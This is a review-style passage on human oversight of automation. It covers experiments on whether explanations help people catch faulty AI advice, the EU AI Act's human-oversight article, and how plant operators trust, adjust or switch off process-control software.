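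People did notice that something was wrong. Their own ratings differed from the inaccurate scores by an average of 27 points, compared with 15 for the accurate ones. The chart should have helped participants see the algorithm's mistakes, but those who had it stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who did not. It also made them feel that they understood the algorithm better (3.0 against 2.6 on a five-point scale). Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that an explanation can be convincing whatever it contains.

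The effect was small, and the researchers found it in an exploratory analysis after their planned tests of explanations had shown no effect. Every wrong score was also too low. Checking the chart against the CV would have meant comparing five factors, and the average participant finished the whole study in 13 minutes.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 participants first judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than 15,000 dollars, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. The researchers had altered the data so that the system was right only half the time. On average, participants switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to a correct one 0.6 times, so the advice did more harm than good.

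Matschak and colleagues argue that explanations have opposing effects. With other attitudes held constant, people who found the system more transparent were less likely to adopt its mistakes. But they also thought it was more competent and bore more of the responsibility, and people with these attitudes adopted more mistakes. The direct path (−0.26) and the indirect paths (0.43) sum to 0.17, so greater perceived transparency went with more adopted mistakes overall.

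This is a plausible account of why explanations can mislead, but the evidence for it is only correlational. The researchers assigned the explanations at random but measured transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire at the end, so people who had often followed the system may have described it as clear and competent to justify what they had done. The direct correlation between receiving explanations and adopting mistakes was 0.105, which is not significant in a sample of 200. The experiment therefore does not show that explanations made people worse at rejecting bad advice, and there is no sign that explanations helped.

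The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of an algorithm. They chose less accurately when the algorithm's recommendation was wrong and came with a limited, easy-to-follow explanation.

Explanations may still expose faults when people can check them against independent facts. People had such facts in the convoy, and with the fog display that drivers could check against real traffic. The job applicants' CVs also contained such facts, but checking them took more effort, and nothing prompted participants to do so.

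### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act assumes

European law relies heavily on people to stop machines' mistakes. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system.

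The article does not yet apply to these systems. Mills reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's third annex. For other high-risk systems, the date is now August 2028. The human oversight duty itself has not changed. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also expects the Act to take full effect in 2028. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments merely bought time, although her objection is that the Act demands too much.

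Article 14 will cover only some operators. The third annex includes safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. But for cars, aircraft, trains and ships' equipment, the Act leaves such requirements mainly to each sector's own rules, such as the regulation on driver assistance described earlier.

The experiments support part of the article's approach. Gegoff's participants made better use of explanations when they knew the aid was unreliable, which suggests that operators should learn a system's limits. But a general warning does little by itself. Tatasciore's students had heard that the aid was only "reasonably reliable" and still accepted more than a quarter of its bad advice. Pharmer's students also knew their aid was imperfect, but in the first experiment they followed two-thirds of its wrong turns.

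Understanding a system and being able to override it are also not enough when the fault is hard to see. Olson and Sarter's pilots were qualified on the aircraft and were allowed to refuse changes, but they could not refuse one they had not noticed. Hunsicker's participants felt they understood the algorithm better and were less inclined to correct it. A provider that used users' reports of understanding as proof of compliance would have counted this result as a success.

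The EDPS makes a broader case against easy assumptions about oversight, while stressing that it is not interpreting the law. It argues that explanations usually clarify routine decisions and may not reveal that a system has met a situation it cannot handle, which is when oversight matters most. Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, it sets out four conditions for effective oversight:

- The operator has a means of intervening and overriding.
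- The operator has the information needed to judge the system's decisions.
- The operator has the agency to override a decision when that is appropriate.
- The operator intends to reduce the risks and not, for example, to meet a target.

Article 14 mainly addresses the first two. Another article of the Act requires organisations to give the people who oversee a system the necessary training and authority, but formal authority can have little effect. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, and advisers could change the result. According to the EDPS, the advisers had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes. A train driver whose employer criticises every needless stop is under similar pressure. In signal detection terms, this pressure raises the driver's criterion for stopping, and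 a better explanation does not remove the pressure.

The EDPS's examples, mostly from public administration, show how oversight can fail but not how often. Some of its advice also goes beyond the evidence. It recommends that systems display confidence scores, but displaying them brought no overall improvement in the experiments with ships and uninhabited vehicles.

Its warning against using oversight to excuse a poor system is easier to support. In the example of 1,000 plans, the operator without an explanation let 30 of the 50 faulty plans through. Halving the number of faulty plans would reduce this to 15, even if the operator became no more skilled. The explanation that exposed faults also reduced it to 15, but designers can't be sure of producing such an explanation.

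Most of the people who judged wrong advice in these experiments were students or people recruited online, with at most an hour or two of training, so the figures may not apply to trained crews like those studied in simulated nuclear control rooms. A regulator could require a provider to test its real operators by planting faults in a simulator, and to report both H and F. Estimating a hit rate of 40 per cent to within ten percentage points takes about 90 faulty plans, or more if the same few operators judge them all. If only one plan in 20 were faulty, as in the example, the test would need about 1,800 plans in total. Providers will be tempted to plant faults more often, but operators who meet a fault every few minutes will look harder for them than they would at work.

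## Do the findings hold in control rooms and process plants?

Drivers, pilots and air traffic controllers usually judge one plan at a time and see the result within seconds or minutes. In a refinery, a paper mill or a nuclear power station, the process may take hours to settle after an operator changes a temperature or a flow. Other conditions change in the meantime, so the operator may never find out whether the decision was right.

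Plants also have many more quantities to control, and these affect one another. *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC)* (Ranjan and Kaisare, 2020) describes large chemical plants with hundreds of simple controllers, each keeping one measurement near its target, and more advanced software above them to meet goals for the whole process. Heating one reactor may change the pressure, the composition of the product and the load on equipment further along. An explanation of one adjustment may therefore have to cover several consequences, although a plant operator usually has more time to read it than a driver with ten seconds to object.

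The override option also works differently in a plant than in a car. A driver who refuses a lane change refuses only that one, and the car can suggest another a minute later. A plant operator who dislikes what a controller is doing can switch it to manual for hours, which blocks in advance everything the controller would have done, including sound actions.

Trained crews do this work on long shifts and, like the British railway signallers, know their automation from years of use.

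### Running a pump by hand or automatically

The best-known experiments on the choice between manual and automatic control use a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Raw milk flows from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk heated to between 70 and 85°C counts as pasteurised, cooler milk returns to the vat, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. Operators control the heating themselves and can either type in pump rates or have them set automatically.

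Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, report two experiments with this plant. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and took over by hand when they did not. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's output. Operators who distrusted one function of a component also trusted its other functions less, but their distrust did not spread to a separate automatic component. An operator who notices that a pump's displayed flow rate is false may therefore doubt how well it pumps but still trust the heater.

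### Trust minus self-confidence

An operator who switches the automation off has to do the job instead, so the choice depends on self-confidence as well as trust. John Lee and Neville Moray studied both in a similar plant. In his thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), Lee found that operators' use of automatic control followed their trust in it combined with their confidence in their own manual control. People tend to use the automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and to work by hand when the reverse is true.

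In simplified form, the relation is

U(now) = φ × U(before) + a × (T − S) + b.

U is the percentage of time the operator leaves the controller in automatic, T is trust and S is self-confidence. φ is the extent to which people keep doing what they did before, a is the effect of the difference between trust and self-confidence, and b is a person's general leaning for or against automation.

In an invented example, φ = 0.5, a = 5 and b = 25, and an operator rates trust and self-confidence from 1 to 10. A fault then appears, and the operator's trust drops by half.

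| Trial | Trust | Self-confidence | Difference | Time in automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 8 | 5 | 3 | 80% |
| First with the fault | 4 | 5 | −1 | 60% |
| Second | 4 | 5 | −1 | 50% |
| Third | 4 | 5 | −1 | 45% |

This operator gradually settles at 40 per cent. A colleague who trusts the pump just as little, but whose self-confidence is only 3, would settle at 60 per cent. A manager who looked only at the log would conclude that the colleague trusted the pump more.

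In John Lee's data, a model of this general kind accounted for 61 to 87 per cent of the variation in the use of three automatic controllers. That is a very good fit for human behaviour, but some of the fit may come from the terms for habit and personal preference, which would predict a good deal of the variation even if trust and self-confidence had no influence.

The relation helps in thinking about explanations because an explanation mainly affects T. Operators might refuse a sound controller because they overrate their own skill, or keep a poor one because they are afraid to work by hand. In these cases, a better explanation of the machine's actions may change little, and practice at manual control might help more.

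### What happened when the pump went wrong

In Lee and Moray's first experiment, trust fell when a fault appeared, then partly recovered while the fault continued. Operators probably learned how the faulty pump behaved and found ways to compensate. Even brief faults had effects that lasted for several trials. In a later experiment in the thesis, operators checked automation more often when they distrusted it, which fits what Muir and Moray had seen.

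A more recent replication, Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), produced less clear-cut results. Lee rebuilt the plant and trained 12 students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan until they could run it well, which took about ten sessions on average. The students then worked with nine versions of the pump, one for each combination of flow and display. The pump delivered the requested flow, 10 per cent too much, or an amount that varied at random, and its display was accurate, 10 per cent too high, or randomly wrong. The analysis covers only nine students because the other three let the plant crash.

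Trust averaged 83 out of 100 with the accurate display and 75 with the randomly wrong one. Faults in the pumping had no significant overall effect on trust, although with only nine students the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss. The pumping faults did affect milk output, and scores were lowest when the pump consistently delivered too much. The students still seem to have reacted more to the display fault, which they could see, than to the pumping faults.

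The students' trust was also only weakly related to whether they used the automation. The correlation was 0.31, so trust accounted for about a tenth of the variation in use, whereas Muir and Moray had reported a high correlation. Three of the nine students ran the pump by hand throughout, and three left it in automatic throughout. Judging from the overall average, the other three used automatic about 92 per cent of the time. Most of the students chose one mode and kept to it, so the data contain little switching for a model to explain.

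The replication also differed from the original on what best predicts trust. Muir and Moray had found that new operators' trust depended mainly on faith, the expectation that the pump would cope with situations they had not yet seen. In Jieun Lee's experiment, dependability was the best predictor from the start. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) also report this result in *Revisiting human-machine trust*. If the newer result is right, designers can influence even a beginner's trust by showing what the machine does reliably and where it fails.

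### Three experiments with nuclear crews

Working in a control room is very different from being a student in front of a laptop. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in simulators of a complete nuclear plant.

In the first two experiments, the displays made the automation of single components easier to see. This automation included interlocks, which block unsafe actions; controllers, which regulate quantities such as pressure; and programs that switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that this transparency appears to have improved the crews' performance. In the third experiment, an automated agent with its own displays carried out whole procedures, and the benefit did not recur.

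An earlier paper, *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Skjerve, Strand and colleagues, 2002), very probably describes the first two experiments. Operators had to handle two types of automation malfunction. One display showed the automation's activity in graphics and words, while the other left operators to infer it. The first experiment found no clear effect on how well the operators and the automation performed together, but it revealed what was wrong with the display. The second found a clear benefit. Even with single components, whether transparency helps may depend on the details of the design.

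One possible explanation for the third result is that a procedure is harder to make visible than a component. An operator can take in a valve controller's target, current value and perhaps a limit at a glance, but an agent that starts up a reactor takes many steps over hours, and the reason for each step depends on the state of the whole plant. The agent's separate displays may also have drawn attention away from the plant.

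Slides by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, suggest further reasons. They describe a 2009 experiment that is very probably the third one. The automation took the plant from a cold start to half power, and the crews stepped in when something failed. The crews had never worked with automation that ran the whole plant. The experiment also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario difficulty, any of which could have hidden a modest effect of transparency.

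The slides also report that the researchers searched the recordings for moments when crews had fallen out of the loop. Experts examined the 17 probable cases, and the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. If the crews had kept track of the plant unaided, a more transparent display could have helped them only a little.

These explanations predict different results, so further experiments could separate them.

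| Possible reason | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures are harder to make visible than components | The type of automation, with displays of the same design | Transparency helps only with components |
| Separate displays divided the crew's attention | Where the same information appears | It helps when it appears next to the equipment concerned |
| Crews were new to the agent | Weeks of practice | The benefit appears with experience |
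| Crews had not lost track of the plant | How hard the agent's faults are to notice | It helps only with faults that crews otherwise miss |

Testing one or two of these reasons at a time, with enough planted faults and sound actions to calculate d′, would give a clearer answer. Researchers are tempted to vary everything in one experiment, as they did in 2009, because crews of licensed operators are scarce and simulator time is expensive.

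In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) are also unconvinced by the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, the three-level scheme behind many displays in this field. They find its effects on performance, trust, workload and situation awareness mixed or weak. They also note that researchers put the same kind of information at different levels in different displays, which makes the results hard to combine.

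They add that engineers in other fields use "transparent" in the opposite sense, for technology so well designed that its users do not notice it. A plant has too much automation for operators to follow all of it, and leaving a fail-safe device in the background can free their attention. But the device must actually be fail-safe. Boeing deliberately kept an automatic function of the 737 MAX out of pilots' view, and two aircraft crashed after faulty sensor readings triggered it.

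### Process control that operators switch off

The clearest examples of plant operators rejecting automation involve advanced process control, software that continually adjusts many settings at once. The usual kind is model predictive control, which uses a mathematical model of the plant to predict how the process will respond to possible changes in those settings. It selects the changes that keep the predicted results closest to their targets without breaking any limits, and repeats the calculation every minute or so.

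Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues (2015), in *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, write that operators may switch model predictive control software off whenever they do not understand its actions, possibly for the rest of the shift. Their example is a paper dryer whose controller adjusts two steam pressures to keep two moisture readings on target, one partway through the machine and one at the end. A disturbance makes the paper too wet at both points, and the second steam pressure reaches its maximum.

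Two separate controllers would bring the first reading back to target but leave the second too high, because the second controller has no steam left to add. The predictive controller instead overdries the paper at the first point so that it is less wet at the end. Suppose the final reading would otherwise be one percentage point too high, and any extra drying at the first point lowers the final reading by the same amount. The software typically looks for the smallest sum of squared errors. That sum is 0² + 1² = 1 with separate control and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 when the error is shared equally, so the software shares it.

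To an operator accustomed to separate controllers, the software seems to have overshot and spoiled a reading that was fine. This resembles the air traffic controllers' rejection of safe solutions that differed from their own, but here the operator can't easily work out the reason from the result. Even an engineer may find it hard when there are dozens of variables.

Forbes and colleagues recommend showing operators where the software expects the process to go and which limits are constraining it, and discussing examples of moves that look wrong but are right. In the dryer, a message that the second steam pressure was at its maximum would explain most of what the operator saw. Forbes and colleagues also warn of the opposite reaction, in which operators hand everything over to the software and blame it for every problem.

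### Other reasons for switching it off

Howard Boder, a control engineer with 39 years in the industry, agrees in *Switching off* that some operators turn the software off because nobody has taught them how it works, as when a new operator has missed the training. But most of the other reasons he lists would remain even if the software gave good explanations. Its model may no longer match the plant, its designers may have left out a limit that matters to the operators, or it may not make their work easier. Some operators also like to run the plant themselves.

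Switching the software off can be good oversight. An operator who sees it steering the process toward the wrong target because its model is out of date is right to stop it, and an explanation that persuaded them to leave it on would do harm. This situation is probably not rare, since Forbes and colleagues cite a survey in Japan in which a third of users said that dealing with declining performance was a major problem.

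Boder also describes operators taking back control less visibly, by gradually narrowing the range within which the software may change each flow, temperature or pressure. At one oil refinery, they had narrowed so many ranges that the optimising software had no room left to optimise, and it then stayed off for a long time. If an operator narrows a flow's allowed range from 90–120 units to 109–110, the software may still be on, but the operator has in effect fixed the flow. Counting the hours the software is on can therefore greatly overstate how far operators rely on it.

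Dietvorst's participants were more willing to use a forecasting model when they could make small adjustments, but in a plant, small adjustments by successive shifts can add up until the software is useless. Some plants prevent this by locking the limits, so that operators can do little more than turn the software on or off. Boder says this forces engineers to deal with the underlying problem, but also takes useful freedom away from good operators. Plants might keep the benefit of adjustment and avoid the build-up by letting operators narrow a range for one shift, after which it would return to normal unless they gave a reason.

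Long periods of automatic control can also weaken operators' manual skills. In Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC*, a practitioner says that operators quickly lose their feel for how far to move the settings by hand once the software is out of service. Their self-confidence would then fall, and the difference between trust and self-confidence in John Lee's relation would grow even if they had no more reason to trust the software. They might then leave a faulty controller on because they are more afraid of running the process by hand.

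All this evidence comes from experienced engineers, who have seen many plants but also build or sell the software that operators reject. They may notice an operator's misunderstanding more readily than a fault in their own design. Ranjan and Kaisare found few studies that measured operators' difficulties systematically, and proposed measuring them with a simulated plant that has two reactors and a separator. The simulation records every keystroke and mouse movement and can include disturbances and failures. To find out how often a lack of understanding is to blame, researchers would have to compare how often operators switch off the software when its moves are correct but surprising and when its moves are wrong.

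### AI advice on faults and maintenance

Newer systems use AI to diagnose faults and recommend responses. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) tested such a system with 30 people who had to diagnose anomalies. Ten worked with a highly accurate AI agent, ten with a moderately accurate one and ten with a poor one. Everyone completed one session with explanations of the agent's recommendations and one without.

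With explanations, participants performed better, understood the situation better, and were more confident and trusting. This is one of the more favourable results for explanations, and it includes performance as well as opinions. The agent's accuracy affected performance, workload and confidence, but people who worked with the less accurate agent did not trust it significantly less than others trusted the more accurate one.

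That is a worrying but weak sign for calibration. Each participant worked with an agent of only one accuracy level and had nothing to compare it with. With ten people per group, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference in trust between two groups only if the difference was very large, about 1.3 standard deviations. Performance generally rose, but this does not show whether explanations helped people reject wrong diagnoses or only accept more of the correct ones.

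Evidence from production lines is much more limited. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* (Apak, 2026), three experienced operators of a press line in car manufacturing dealt with four simulated machine faults. One interface gave only warnings and error codes, while the other added causes, an indication of confidence and recommended repairs. Apak concludes that the fuller interface made trust more balanced and warnings less effortful to interpret.

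With only three participants, the study cannot support much of a conclusion, and Apak presents it as exploratory. The paper also gives no scores for trust, workload, speed or accuracy, so readers cannot judge the size of any difference. The operators saw the same faults with both interfaces, so they would have had practice by the time they used the second. Still, they were sceptical even of apparently correct warnings if these disrupted the normal flow of work. This is worth following up because an explanation may have to cover why a repair can't wait as well as what is wrong.

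Maintenance would be a good place to test what an explanation should contain, because wrong recommendations are costly but operators seldom have to respond within seconds. Suppose an AI system recommends stopping a press to replace a bearing. It could give no reason, a reason for its choice ("vibration has risen by 30 per cent"), or reasons on both sides ("vibration has risen by 30 per cent, but the motor temperature is normal and a technician moved the sensor yesterday"). Only the last version includes reasons the recommendation might be wrong. It should help most when the advice is faulty, but it could also lead operators to reject sound advice more often. Skraaning and colleagues mention a project with the telecommunications company Ericsson on transparency in this kind of maintenance, which is scheduled according to a machine's measured condition.

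Much of the other recent work is still about building systems and testbeds. *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) responds to economic pressure to automate the next generation of reactors more fully. In *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing*, Shahab, Destro and Braatz (2025) reviewed work on digital twins, computer models that exchange data with a real process and can help control it. They found that developers concentrate on the technology and often overlook the operators. They warn that operators in a highly automated plant may have to act only after the automation has failed, and may not know whether they are facing a malfunction or a cyberattack.

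### The sense of control in a slow process

None of the process experiments described here measured operators' sense of control directly. The researchers asked about trust, self-confidence and workload, or recorded performance and the use of automation. Self-confidence is the closest of these to a sense of control, but it is a belief about how well one could run the plant by hand. An operator may have that confidence and still feel little control while the software runs the plant.

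The results from cars, trains and simulated aircraft may not carry over. People usually feel less in control when an effect is delayed, and in a plant the delay can be a thousand times longer than in those experiments. Temporal binding, which researchers have tested over delays of a few seconds at most, can't be used for a temperature that takes an hour to respond. But if Ueda and colleagues are right that someone operating a tanker could receive more assistance than someone moving a cursor before feeling a loss of control, so could someone running a distillation column.

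Researchers could start by asking crews in a simulator to rate, every half hour, how much control they feel they have, while varying whether the software shows its predictions and whether operators can adjust its limits. They could also calculate how much the operators' settings change the product. Operators who have narrowed the software's limits may have considerable actual control even during hours when they touch nothing, but nobody has yet shown whether they feel that control.
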